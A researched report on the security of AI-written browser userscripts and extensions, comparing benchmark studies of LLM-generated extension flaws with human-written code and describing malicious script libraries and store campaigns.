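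The policy can block more than its name suggests. In the discussion that followed Lulejian's *Important Announcement* (2025), Patrick Kettner of Google said that blocking `userScripts` would block the entire extension, not just its ability to run scripts. woxxom at first disagreed, then tested the policy and found that it could block the permission alone only if the extension listed it as optional. This may not matter to an employer who wants no userscript managers at all. In Partridge's thread, woxxom had described a way to block the permission for all extensions and then allow it for chosen ones.

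In June, Microsoft (2026) announced a monitoring feature for Edge, off by default, that lets administrators see which extensions staff have installed and assess each extension's risk. A list of extensions would show that an employee has Tampermonkey, but not that a script in it reads the company's payroll pages.

### The complaint about control

Some developers see these restrictions as interference with their own computers. In guest271314's *How does deprecating --locad-extension for Chrome "enhance the security and stability"* (2025), a developer who used the flag to load about 20 extensions wrote, "I'm on my own machine, loading code I wrote," and could not see how people would attack themselves by typing a command.

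Greg Thompson, who works on Chromium, replied that nobody had decided this developer was untrustworthy. Malware gets onto computers by other means and then uses the flag to interfere with the browser. Another participant cited malware that had altered browser shortcuts to load a hidden extension. Google had the same problem in 2015, when it stopped most installations from outside its store. Chromium's *Chrome Extension Developer FAQ for upcoming changes in May 2015* explains that a simple setting to allow such installations would not have worked on Windows or Mac, because Chrome could not tell whether the user or a malicious program had changed it.

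This is a good argument for removing the flag, though removing it hurts some people who have legitimate uses for it. In January 2026 Nick Sweeting, who maintains the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, asked Google for an exception with several safeguards, including a separate browser profile. Dunk replied that such safeguards were less effective than removing the flag and that Google was unlikely to add them.

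The case for the userscript switch is weaker, because its main purpose is to protect people from their own misunderstanding. Dunk wrote in Partridge's thread in May 2024 that Google wanted "some friction" so that people would not accept a dialog without understanding it. A developer replied that the original rule had made customer support very difficult, and that some customers were still confused despite added instructions. Chrome 138 addressed the complaint about a global setting, but users still have to go to the extensions page.

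People can still run any userscript they like, so they lose little control. But the extra steps may not do much to protect someone who is following an assistant's instructions. Google's documentation provides the steps for developers to copy into their own guides, and an assistant can list them just as easily. The user can then find the page and click the switch without reading the warning.

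## How often is chatbot-written extension code insecure?

Browsers will run code that nobody has reviewed, so a non-programmer depends heavily on the quality of the assistant's code. For extensions, the main evidence is a large test of older models. In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write Chrome extensions and checked them for security flaws. Depending on the model, between 18.6% and 50% of the requests led to at least one flawed extension. These figures overstate the risk to a single user because the researchers made each request 12 times. Across all nine models, about one extension in nine had a flaw.

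### How the test worked

Liu and colleagues built ChromeSecBench, a set of requests based on Chrome extensions that three earlier research projects had found to be vulnerable. For each of 140 extensions, none longer than 1,000 lines of code, they wrote a short description of what it did, such as automating job applications on a particular website. Much like a non-programmer's request, the descriptions were in plain language and gave no instructions for building the extension.

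Each model received each request 12 times, for a total of 1,680 attempts per model. The prompt included a reduced version of the original extension's manifest and an instruction to make sure that the extension worked "correctly and securely".

The researchers looked for flaws using CoCo, a static analyser, which examines code without running it. CoCo traces untrusted data from where it can enter an extension, such as a message from a web page, and reports a flaw if the data can reach a sensitive function, such as the one that downloads files. It analyses the content script and the background script together, because many flaws only appear in how the two communicate. CoCo could process 94.7% to 98.8% of each model's extensions.

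The researchers then checked 200 extensions by hand, half of which CoCo had flagged. They found no false alarms and two missed flaws. The generated extensions averaged about 200 lines and used simple code, so CoCo's accuracy is plausible. But in the manual check, the researchers confirmed only that data could flow along a dangerous path and didn't test whether an attacker could exploit it.

### Four types of flaw

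In all four types of flaw, an extension lets someone outside it use or influence its privileged browser functions.

The most common type of flaw exposes private browser data. In one attempt at an extension to manage logins to the US patent office's website, GPT-4o wrote a background script that sent the login cookie in response to any request, without checking where the request came from. Across all nine models, 545 extensions mishandled cookies and 497 mishandled bookmarks or history. Another 707 exposed data that the extension had saved, which could be anything from a display setting to account details. Some extensions appear in more than one of these counts.

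Another type of mistake lets outsiders choose which address the extension fetches. GPT-4o wrote a crossword downloader that would request any address it received in a message. The researchers found this mistake, which the recipe extension also had, in 267 extensions.

In 187 extensions, an outsider could choose a file for the browser to download. For example, an image-saving extension took the image's address from its content script and passed it straight to the download function. A hostile page could therefore replace the picture with malware, though the user would still have to open the file.

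The rarest and potentially most serious type, found in 54 extensions, is code execution, where data from outside ends up in code that the extension runs. The published example is probably less dangerous than the name sounds. In that example, GPT-4o's job-application extension accepts a message without checking its sender and puts the contents into a line of code. But it first converts the contents with a standard JavaScript function whose output browsers normally treat as plain data. An outsider might be able to trigger an unwanted job application but probably couldn't run their own code. The example also depends on a function that Manifest V3 no longer offers.

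A userscript with `@grant none` has no privileged functions to expose, so most of these flaws could not occur in the monthly total script. The script could still insert a stranger's payment reference into the page as code, which is the mistake described at the start. None of the four types covers that mistake, so ChromeSecBench does not estimate how often models make it.

### From requests to attempts

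The study's main figure is the share of its 140 requests, or "scenarios", for which a model produced at least one flawed extension in 12 attempts. The share of all attempts that produced a flawed extension is more relevant to a person who asks once and installs the result. The table gives both figures, and the second is calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Scenarios with at least one flawed attempt | Flawed attempts out of 1,680 | Share of attempts |
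|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 18.6% | 108 | 6.4% |
| o3-mini | 28.6% | 193 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 115 | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.7% | 118 | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39.3% | 185 | 11.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.0% | 195 | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44.3% | 251 | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 277 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0% | 199 | 11.8% |

Liu and colleagues published scenario rates of 50% for Llama and 40% for DeepSeek-V3, but they seem to have swapped the two. Their breakdown by task adds up to 55 flawed scenarios for Llama and 70 for DeepSeek-V3, and the rates in the table follow that breakdown.

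GPT-4o produced at least one flawed extension in 29% of the 140 scenarios, but only 7% of its attempts were flawed. The flaws were concentrated in 41 scenarios, where on average 2.8 of the 12 attempts were flawed. CoCo found no flaws in any attempt at the other 99. If the flaws had been spread at random over all the scenarios, about 57% would have had at least one. The risk therefore depends a great deal on what the user asks for, and an average over all requests is a poor guide to most of them.

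The scenario rate is still useful to a company that runs an assistant. If thousands of people make the same request, some will get the flawed version even if most attempts are fine. The rate also matters to a user who keeps asking for changes, since each rewrite may introduce a flaw.

| What the extension was for | Scenarios | Lowest and highest rate among the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and identity | 6 | 50–83% |
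| Cookies | 9 | 56–78% |
| Bookmarks, history and tabs | 34 | 15–74% |
| Printers and other outside systems | 8 | 0–75% |
| Exchanging data with online services | 11 | 0–73% |
| Downloads | 14 | 14–64% |
| Processing data, such as past prices | 22 | 9–50% |
| Automating repetitive tasks | 12 | 17–42% |
| Changing the content of pages | 16 | 6–31% |
| Tools for web developers | 8 | 0–25% |

These are scenario rates too, and some are based on very few requests. The 83% for logins is five scenarios out of six, and the 78% for cookies is seven out of nine. The pattern still makes sense, because an extension that manages cookies has to be able to read them, so a carelessly written message handler can expose them, while an extension that only rearranges a page has less to leak. Most of what people make with AI customisation tools is closer to rearranging a page, where the rates were among the lowest.

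### Did reasoning models do worse?

Liu and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, wrote less secure extensions than simpler models. Three of the nine models were reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more flawed extensions than any other model, but the other two, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had the lowest scenario rates.

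The case against o3-mini rests on its "vulnerability density" of 4.83, the highest in the study, which the paper describes as the average number of vulnerabilities per affected scenario. Dividing o3-mini's 193 flawed extensions by its 40 affected scenarios gives this number, and the same division reproduces the other models' figures. The density is therefore the average number of flawed extensions among the 12 attempts at a scenario, counting only scenarios with at least one flawed attempt. o3-mini's high figure means that when it made a mistake on a request, it tended to repeat it. It doesn't mean that each of its extensions contained more flaws.

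Of all attempts by the three reasoning models, 11.5% were flawed, compared with 10.5% for the other six models. With so few models and such large differences within each group, this one-percentage-point gap is almost no evidence about whether reasoning affects the rate of flaws.

### What ChromeSecBench cannot tell us

Every request describes an extension that a human developer had built insecurely, so the set probably overrepresents tasks where these mistakes are easy to make. The rates for everyday requests may well be lower.

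Liu and colleagues also didn't try to exploit the flaws or check whether the extensions worked. Several of their examples accept messages from outside the extension. By default, Chrome delivers these messages from other extensions, but a web page can send them only if the receiving extension's manifest lists that page's site. The patent-office extension might therefore send its cookie to a hostile extension in the same browser but still be safe from nearly every website.

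Because the prompts supplied a manifest, the study can't show whether models would give extensions too many permissions. For the woman with the monthly total, an overly broad match rule may matter more than any of the four flaw types. The supplied permissions may also have influenced the code. One login extension had permission to download files, and GPT-4o added a download feature that didn't check where files came from. However, the flaw rate did not fall noticeably when the researchers removed the manifest from the image-saving request, the only one of the 140 they tested this way.

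Finally, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and someone who asks an assistant for an extension today will almost certainly be using a newer one.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated ChromeSecBench with models from 2026, and the secure-coding benchmarks that do test current models don't seem to cover extensions. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares nine of these benchmarks, including its own, and describes none as covering browser extensions. Its results are still relevant because some of the weaknesses it tests are similar to the extension flaws.

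Researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the affected code from each project. An AI coding agent then had to rewrite the code from a description of what it should do, with no mention of security. Each vulnerability became three tasks: rewriting the function, the whole file, or a large part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and ran an attack against it. This is better evidence than a static analyser can give, because the attack either succeeds or fails.

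The six models, all from 2026, wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best, even though Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of its attempts. The average for JavaScript tasks was 27%.

Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult vulnerabilities, mostly in large projects, and every task contains a known opportunity to make a security mistake. A script that adds up payments may contain no such opportunity, so the results don't show that three quarters of the extensions these models write are insecure. The models did no worse on security when they wrote more of the project themselves, and GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly better. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and recreate the original flaw. If so, securing a small extension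 written from scratch may be easier.

Models did best on memory errors, where the necessary checks sit beside the code they are writing, and worst where security depended on an unstated rule. Only 0.7% of attempts were secure when the program had to hold back certain data, and 2.4% when it had to refuse to contact certain addresses. An extension that gives cookies to anyone who asks, or fetches any address it receives, fails in much the same way. These two results come from 15 vulnerabilities in all, in a different kind of software, so they may not hold for extensions. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that newer models have stopped making the mistakes in ChromeSecBench.

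Chatbots often write insecure code despite seeming to know the rules for secure code. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,382 questions about established secure-coding rules for *SoK*, and current models scored far above chance. The same models often failed to apply the rules when they wrote functions and web applications. Some programs appeared to follow the relevant rule and were still open to attack. An assistant might therefore explain correctly why a background script should check who sent a message, and then write one that doesn't. A non-programmer who asks whether the code is secure can learn little about it from a knowledgeable answer.

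Training may reduce the problem. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents that wrote insecure code were less likely to plan or test for security needs the user hadn't mentioned. Training that explicitly covered these steps improved results on four benchmarks, including on types of weakness absent from the training.

### Does it help to ask for secure code?

All the rates in ChromeSecBench come from prompts that asked for a secure extension. That instruction clearly wasn't enough to prevent insecure code. It may have helped, but the study didn't test prompts without it.

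More specific instructions seemed to work better. Liu and colleagues told models to check where input came from and to avoid exposing sensitive information, and gave them examples of secure code. For the patent-office request, this led to a version that accepted messages only from within the extension. They report no rates for these trials, so we don't know how often this approach works. A non-programmer is also unlikely to think of such an instruction, because writing it requires knowing what could go wrong.

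The share of flawed scenarios rose to 60% or more in some cases when the researchers described how the original extension had implemented its features or which browser functions it had used. The originals were all vulnerable, so the descriptions may have led the models to copy a bad design. A user who pastes in technical instructions from an old forum post could have the same problem.

Wu and colleagues tested a general reminder by running four of their models again with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of tasks that were both working and secure rose from about 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 16 to 17 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of tasks with working code fell by no more than about three points for any of the four.

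Even with the reminder, models rarely worked out which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse, and those are the problems most relevant to extensions. The survey by Jha and colleagues reports that prompts about security change which weaknesses appear without reliably reducing how many there are. Still, the gains that Wu's team measured with recent models are large enough to make the reminder worth adding, and a sensible assistant would behave as if the user had added it.

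### Are human developers any better?

A rate of one flawed extension in nine would be less worrying if extensions written by human developers were flawed at least as often, but the nearest baseline is old. In *EmPoWeb*, Somé (2019) examined 78,315 extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Opera, looking for ones that a website could exploit by sending them messages. A static analyser flagged 3,996. Somé checked these by hand and confirmed that 197 were exploitable, about 0.25% of all those examined.

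The two studies counted different things, so their results don't show that human developers were over 40 times safer than the models. Somé included every kind of extension, many of which never communicate with websites, and counted only attacks he confirmed. Liu's team chose risky tasks and counted dangerous data flows. Only about 5% of the extensions that Somé's analyser flagged turned out to be exploitable. CoCo is much more accurate than that early tool, so a larger share of the extensions it flags would be exploitable, but surely not all of them.

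ChromeSecBench doesn't fairly compare the models with human developers. For every request, a human developer had already published a vulnerable extension, because the researchers picked those extensions for their flaws. The models avoided the flaws CoCo looks for in about 89% of attempts. A fair test would give the same 140 descriptions to a new group of developers, and nobody seems to have done that.

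Many of the flaws Somé found were probably intentional. About 72% of the 197 extensions could be exploited only from particular websites, often ones the developer seemed to have deliberately given special access. When a model leaves out a check, the omission is presumably accidental, but the user is exposed in both cases.

Interviews give a better idea of why people write insecure extensions. In 2024, Agarwal, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 21 people involved in making published extensions for *I have no idea how to make it safer*. Most had studied computer science. Seventeen also worked on two small programming tasks. The researchers had hidden unnecessary permissions in the manifests, including access to all websites, and asked the participants whether they would change anything before publishing. Eight of the 17 reported no permission problem, and only six suggested narrowing the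 access to websites.

Six participants also said they hadn't considered that a malicious website might attack an extension, which is the kind of attack ChromeSecBench tests for, and five thought it unrealistic. In one task, participants had to show an Amazon page inside another site, which Amazon's security settings prevent. Most of those who finished removed the protection, and half of them took their whole solution from a popular answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Seven consulted ChatGPT, but most of its suggestions didn't work.

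The study had only 21 participants, too few to show how common these habits are, but its findings make it hard to treat ordinary extension developers as a high standard. The developers still had an advantage over people who can't read the code, who wouldn't know that there was a choice between approaches. Ten of the 15 developers who discussed the Amazon task said that changing a site's security settings was dangerous, and several suggested opening the page in a new tab instead.

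Flaws in published extensions can also last a long time. A study by Sheryl Hsu, Manda Tran and Aurore Fass, reported in Computing's *Google underplaying risk of compromised extensions to Chrome*, found that half of the extensions known to be vulnerable were still in the Chrome Web Store two years after disclosure. When an extension is private, there is usually nobody to discover the flaw.

### Would anyone attack an extension with one user?

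A flaw does harm only if someone exploits it, and a private extension differs most from other vibe-coded software in how an attacker can reach it. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 web applications that AI agents had written almost entirely and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. One was a healthcare platform that exposed its customers' information. Those applications are on the public internet, where anyone can probe them. An extension on one person's computer has no public address, so an attacker has to reach it through a page the user opens or another extension in the same browser.

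The attacker also has to know what to send. Somé could download published extensions, read their code and work out which messages they would act on. Outsiders can't read the code of an extension that an assistant wrote for one person unless that person shares it. They also can't look up the identifier Chrome gives an unpacked extension, because it normally depends on the folder the extension was loaded from. A stranger would rarely find it worthwhile to work all this out for one victim.

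An extension with few users can still be insecure. About 27% of the exploitable extensions in Somé's study had fewer than 100 users. But he looked for flaws rather than attacks, so this doesn't show that anyone had exploited the small ones.

Obscurity could protect these extensions less if assistants write similar code for everyone. Suppose thousands of people ask for an extension that saves images, and a popular model often gives them the same unsafe message handler. A hostile website could then try one message on all its visitors without knowing who has such an extension. ChromeSecBench offers slight support for this, because models often repeated a flaw when given the same request. It doesn't report whether the messages were similar enough for one attack to work on many copies, and none of these studies describes such an attack. Researchers could easily test this by generating a few hundred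 extensions from common requests and comparing them.

Some attacks don't require any knowledge of the extension. A criminal can send the same hostile text to a million mailboxes in the hope that some program will run it as code. If the woman's assistant had written a script that summarised her email and inserted the senders' words into the page without making them safe, the script could run that text. An attacker who already knows the victim, such as a former partner or someone trying to get into her employer's systems, may be willing to spend time on one person.

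The match rule makes a large difference. Of the 197 extensions Somé confirmed as exploitable, only about 55 could be attacked from any website. If an assistant turned the monthly total into an extension that ran only on the bank's transaction page and accepted no outside messages, a hostile page elsewhere could not reach it directly. If the extension had access to all websites, any page she opened could try to attack it.

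A stranger seems unlikely to attack a private script that has a narrow match rule and no special functions, even if its code is flawed. An attack is much more likely if an extension handles cookies or runs on every site, and it is no longer unlikely once the user shares the code. Attackers can then read the code, and a single flaw may give them access to thousands of people.

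## How do malicious scripts and extensions reach users?

People who want to change a website can look for a ready-made script or extension instead of asking an assistant to write one. Others may already have tried it, but its author is usually a stranger, and a few of these authors are thieves. They publish something useful in a script library or extension store, or take over an add-on that people already trust.

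### Malice and mistakes on userscripts.org

*Monkey-in-the-browser* (Van Acker, Nikiforakis and colleagues, 2014) is the fullest study of a script library, but it is now twelve years old. It analysed 86,358 scripts from userscripts.org, then the most popular site for sharing Greasemonkey scripts. The site relied on its users to find malware. They could vote a script "harmful" and explain why in a comment, and at least one user had done so for 626 scripts (0.7%).

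The researchers read the 592 scripts that had at least as many votes for "harmful" as against. They counted a script as malicious if it tried to steal private data or to trick the user into doing something that could earn the attacker money. They found no malice in 466 scripts and confirmed it in the other 126. Of those 126, 70 tried to steal credentials, such as passwords, 25 loaded outside code into the page, 22 sent the user to a different website, and nine were malicious in other ways.

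Van Acker and colleagues concluded that the site's review process was ineffective in 78% of cases, all of them false alarms. Many came from users who had their own ideas of what "harmful" meant. False alarms are unfair to script authors and waste moderators' time, but missed malware is more dangerous. The study didn't measure missed malware, because the researchers checked only flagged scripts for malicious code. The 126 malicious scripts they found, about one in 700, are therefore a minimum.

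The researchers did search the whole library for honest mistakes. A simple static analyser found 1,736 scripts, about 2%, that could insert text from outside into a page as code. ChromeSecBench doesn't cover this payment-reference mistake, so these old, human-written scripts give the nearest available base rate for it. The true rate was probably higher, since the analyser recognised only the plainest cases. But most of these flaws may be useful only to an attacker who can first get text onto the website, as the sender of a payment can. The researchers identified 101 scripts where the attacker wouldn't need to do that.

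Loose address rules were far more common. An attacker could make 60.1% of the scripts run on sites they weren't written for by sending the user to a specially written address. Most of these scripts used the older `@include` line carelessly. The rest had no such line, so Greasemonkey ran them everywhere by default, which some of their authors may have wanted.

A script that runs on the wrong site may do nothing there, but a loose rule about where it runs becomes dangerous if the script also has an injection flaw. In the 944 scripts that had both, an attacker could run code on any page they chose. In 58 scripts, the attacker could also use the script manager's special functions to send requests to any website with the user's cookies and read the replies. The researchers built a working attack on one of the 58, which had 1.2 million installations.

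The fourth most popular script in the library had an injection flaw and almost 40 million installations, although Greasemonkey and Tampermonkey together had almost three million users at the time. The site probably counted repeat downloads. Even so, a great many people had installed the script, and it still had a flaw that a simple analyser could find.

The 60.1% and 58 figures are probably out of date because Tampermonkey now handles `@include` more strictly. The injection flaw depends on the script's own code, so newer script managers don't remove it. Nobody seems to have measured a script library on this scale since.

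### How Greasy Fork polices its scripts

Greasy Fork, a large script library in use today, has stricter rules about what authors may publish. Each script must have a description and may not do things unreasonably outside it. Authors may not publish code that is obfuscated (made deliberately hard to read) or minified (compressed by removing spaces and shortening names). The main part of a script must be on Greasy Fork itself, and authors may load only limited code from elsewhere. They also may not give a script access to sites where it does nothing useful.

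The ban on unreadable code helps non-programmers indirectly, because more experienced users can check a script for them. Non-programmers could also ask an assistant to explain the code before they install it.

Greasy Fork allows features that serve the author instead of the user if the author discloses them in an `@antifeature` line. These include advertising, tracking, cryptocurrency mining, charges for full use and commission on purchases. Such a label is much more useful to non-programmers than source code, but it depends on the author's honesty. In *Considering a new antifeature type* (2025), Greasy Fork's operator proposed another label, for scripts that send a user's login token to an outside server. Some scripts need to do this, for instance to harvest crops in an online farming game while the player is away, but others do it to steal the token. The operator acknowledged that the label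 would not directly prevent malware.

No one reviews scripts before they appear on Greasy Fork. woxxom, a moderator there and the developer who complained about Chrome's Developer Mode, explained why in *Popular scripts, security holes* (2020). The site had simple checks against spam, but woxxom estimated that reviewing every script would take about a hundred full-time staff. woxxom added that there was "exactly zero reason" to trust a random extension in the Chrome Web Store either.

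Greasy Fork depends on users to report bad scripts and on moderators to judge the reports. Script authors get three days to respond to most kinds of report before moderators act, according to a reply in *greasyfork not doing anything about a report i made* (2026). This delay is fair to authors when the complaint is about a poor description or a hidden charge, but it would be long if the script were stealing logins.

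Several cases from 2026 show what the moderators deal with:

- In January they upheld a malware report against a script that logged its users' IP addresses without consent, as Greasy Fork's *Greasyfork Unlisted Detector was reported 2026-01-20 for Malware* (2026) records.
- In March they upheld a complaint that nobody could check a script because its code was obfuscated, in Greasy Fork's *ProjecJc was reported 11-03-2026 for Obfuscated code* (2026).
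- The most serious case was a cheat for an online game. Greasy Fork's *2v2.io ESP Radar + Aimbot was reported 2026-06-01 for Malware* (2026) contains a user's complaint that the script secretly sent players' login tokens to its developer. A moderator upheld it, and the site banned the author.

Another complaint, Greasy Fork's *Amazon Dark Mode was reported 2026-03-04 for Undisclosed antifeature* (2026), concerned a script that a non-programmer might easily install to darken Amazon's pages. A user reported that it also added a code to product links so that its author would earn commission on purchases. The user didn't consider this dangerous, since the buyer's data stayed with Amazon. But the script darkened the page as promised, with no visible sign that it had also changed the links.

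### When a trusted script changes

A script can also become malicious after people have used it safely for years. On 1 February 2025, an attacker took over an inactive author's Greasy Fork account and altered two scripts for people who edit the maps of Waze, a navigation app. According to *URGENT*, a notice on Waze's forum, the new code looked for credit card details and tried to send them to an outside server. Other people restored one script on 3 February and the second the next day. Greasy Fork then found the same code in more scripts, some unrelated to Waze.

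According to the notice, the attack is unlikely to have affected most users, partly because Tampermonkey would not have installed the altered versions automatically. A forum member attributed this to a mistake by the attacker. Tampermonkey would also have shown its `@connect` dialog before letting the scripts contact the unfamiliar server. Users could have stopped the theft at that point, although one forum member remembered seeing a similar warning around that time and thought they might have clicked "allow once".

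The same notice recommends a separate browser profile for Waze, with no logins to banks, shops or personal email. This would limit the damage from a bad script even if its user couldn't read code. It wouldn't help the woman with the monthly total, because her script has to run where she is logged in to her bank.

Greasy Fork had already announced optional two-factor login, which requires a code from an app as well as a password, in *New feature* (2024). By 16 February 2025, authors who had logged in with a password that year needed it to post or update scripts. The Waze notice predicted that this would "essentially eliminate" such takeovers. That seems slightly optimistic, because resetting a password by email skips the second check. The operator accepted this weakness so that authors who lose a phone can still get back in.

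Two-factor login also doesn't protect users when the author makes the harmful change. In December 2025, users complained about a script that improved YouTube's layout. *If you installed "Enhancer for YouTube™* (2025) warns that an update had made the script run on every website. Another user later reported that it was inserting ads and coupons and scanning users' traffic. These reports come from users, not from a moderator. The first warning appeared within hours of the update because someone had noticed odd network traffic. Few non-programmers would have noticed it, but they could benefit from the warning if they happened to see it.

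### Campaigns in the extension stores

Extensions pass through store review, but criminals have found several ways around it. One is to publish or buy a harmless extension and add malicious code later. In August 2026, Zanki's *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, written for the security company Socket, described such a campaign. The attackers built 14 of the 19 extensions and bought the other five from legitimate developers, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). The extensions worked as advertised at first, and the malicious updates arrived over about six months.

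The main target was cryptocurrency. Gridinsoft's *Superior* lists what else the attackers could take, including passwords, anything typed into forms, logged-in Facebook and LinkedIn sessions, and browsing history. The most popular of the extensions restored right-clicking and copying on pages that block them, and had 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Edge. TechSpot's article supports only the claim that the malicious extension exposed these 80,000 people to theft, although its headline says the attackers stole their money.

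An extension that is harmless in its first months can gain both users and an endorsement. ThaiCERT's *Fake TikTok Downloader Extensions on Chrome and Edge* (2026) describes a group of TikTok video downloaders that reached more than 130,000 users and collected data about them and their devices. Many were harmless for their first 6 to 12 months, and some received a "Featured" badge. The security company LayerX found that the campaign had been running for over a year under changing names.

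Professional developers, including those who build extensions, can also be fooled by malicious extensions. ModHeader, which changes the technical headers sent with web requests, had more than 1.6 million downloads when Google and Microsoft removed it in July. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that one version contained hidden code to record which sites people visited and send out the list each day. The code was off by default, so the download figure doesn't show how many people had their browsing recorded.

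Advertising brings in users who were not looking for an extension. In October, *Searchjacked* (Tuckner, 2026), another Socket report, identified 319 extensions that redirected people's web searches. The operators advertised them as tools for finding manuals, converting PDFs or searching more safely, according to *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users* (Arntz, 2026). Most were unlisted in the Chrome Web Store, which means people could install them from a direct link but not find them by searching the store. Someone who needed to convert a PDF clicked an ad and landed on Google's official site, which made the offer look safe.

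The operators could see what people searched for, often with an identifier that linked one person's searches over time, and they earned referral payments from Yahoo and Bing. They could also have sent people to fraudulent pages, but Tuckner found no evidence that they had. The estimate of 13.4 million is for installs over a decade, and the number of people is probably lower because one person can install several extensions, or the same one twice.

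Attackers have quickly exploited interest in AI. In June, Microsoft (2026) described an extension that had branding similar to that of the AI search company Perplexity and sent searches from the browser's address bar through unrelated servers. Microsoft noted that people associate AI tools with legitimacy and install many of them. *Fake AI Assistant Extensions Targeting 260,000 Chrome Users via injected iframes*, a thread on the MalwareTips forum, describes another group of extensions, but a forum thread is weaker evidence than a company's own investigation.

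One of these extensions offered the kind of small change that people now ask assistants to make. When OpenAI began showing ads to free users of ChatGPT, an extension called "ChatGPT Ad Blocker" appeared in the Chrome Web Store. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) found in March that it copied users' ChatGPT conversations and sent them to a private channel on the chat service Discord. A script that hides ads has to run on the page that contains the conversation, so the extension's access would not have looked suspicious.

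Malicious extensions also reach users as tools for customising a social network. Koi Security discovered five extensions, with a combined 500,000-plus installs, that people used to change the look of the Russian site VKontakte. The extensions subscribed users to the attacker's groups without asking and reset their account settings every 30 days. TechRadar's *Over half a million VKontakte accounts hijacked using malicious Chrome extensions* adds that the extensions stole payment data and that the campaign had been running since mid-2025.

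Attackers don't need many installs if the accounts are valuable enough. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Steal Session Cookies and Take Over Enterprise HR/ERP Accounts* (January 2026) reported on five extensions with about 2,300 installs in total. They posed as tools for workplace systems such as Workday and NetSuite, which hold staff and financial records, and sent session cookies to the attackers.

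Store reviewers sometimes take years to catch malicious extensions. In June 2026, Microsoft removed 119 malicious Edge extensions that people had downloaded 2.6 million times since 2021 (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions hiding malware in images*). SC Media and TechSpot both warned that people who had installed the extensions before their removal could still be at risk, although Chrome can disable installed malware. Those people should check their list of extensions and delete the ones named.

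### The Arc Boosts flaw

A browser maker can also create a route for malicious scripts by accident. The Boosts feature in Arc, a browser from The Browser Company, lets people customise a website with their own styling and JavaScript. The company recognised that sharing JavaScript was risky, so it let users share only Boosts that contained none. But the company still stored every Boost on its server so that people could use their own Boosts on several devices.

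In August 2024, a security researcher known as xyz3va found a mistake in the server's access rules that let a user change the recorded creator of a Boost to somebody else. Arc would then run the Boost in that person's browser as if they had made it. An attacker needed the victim's user ID, but the victim didn't have to install or approve anything.

The Browser Company's *CVE-2024-45489 Incident Report* (2024) states that the company learned of the flaw on 25 August and fixed it the next day. The company found from its server logs that only the researcher had reassigned any Boosts, so the flaw harmed no users. It then turned off JavaScript by default in Boosts that arrive from another device, and gave employers a way to disable Boosts altogether.

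The case matters for AI customisation tools because a private script written for one person can still depend on a company's server. Reading every line of their own Boosts would not have made users safer. Any tool that stores scripts on a server and sends them to browsers needs to ensure that only the user can change or add to them. Asking the user before a new script first runs on a device, as Arc now does for JavaScript, would limit the harm if that protection failed.

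### Shared code or code written to order?

A non-programmer who wants a small change to a website can often either install a script or extension that others use or ask an assistant to write a new script. These options have rather different weaknesses.

| | Shared script or extension | Script written to order |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Often a stranger | An assistant, at the user's request |
| Other people who may have looked at it | Users, moderators or store reviewers | Nobody |
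| Later changes | May arrive automatically | Only when the user replaces the code |
| Main danger | Theft by the author, a buyer or someone who takes over the account | Mistakes and more access than the task needs |

Most of the attacks above depended on many people installing the same code. A criminal has little reason to buy a script with one user, and such a script has no library account to break into. If the woman pastes her monthly total script into Tampermonkey, the code stays the same until she changes it, whereas scripts from a shared collection such as Tweeks' can update automatically.

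She still relies on other people's software. An attacker who took control of her userscript manager could reach everything her scripts can reach and more. A `@require` line would also bring a stranger's code into her script. She could avoid that by asking the assistant not to load outside code, which a script that adds up payments doesn't need.

Someone who has a chatbot write her script gives up the chance that other users will notice a problem with it. Users seem fairly good at catching a shared script that has turned malicious. They raised the alarm about the YouTube script within hours, and Waze's community dealt with its altered scripts in two or three days. They have been much worse at finding less obvious mistakes, such as the injection flaw in one of the most popular scripts on userscripts.org. A made-to-order script is much less likely to be malicious than a shared one, and other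 users often miss the kind of mistakes it may contain.

For a small change to one site, asking an assistant for a script looks better than installing a stranger's add-on, provided that the match rule is narrow and the script has no special functions. Darkening a shop's pages and hiding ads in a chatbot are both small changes of this kind, and people who installed strangers' add-ons for them also got unwanted code. The case for a home-made script is weaker when the software needs wide access and constant maintenance, as a password manager or an ad blocker for the whole web does. A well-known product can still be sold or hijacked, but a non-programmer would be unlikely to find the mistakes in a home-made replacement, and no one else would be looking for them.

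## Can web pages and outside code affect what the chatbot writes?

Other people's text and code can get into a script while an assistant is still writing it. To change a page, the assistant usually has to see how it is built, and the page may contain text from strangers. The finished script may also load code from an address that someone else controls.

### What leaves the browser

Tweeks sends a page to a model only while it is making a script. If the woman had Tweeks make the script for her monthly total in October, it would send that month's transactions to the model, but November's would stay in her browser. If the bank later redesigned the page and she asked Tweeks to repair the script, Tweeks would send the page again.

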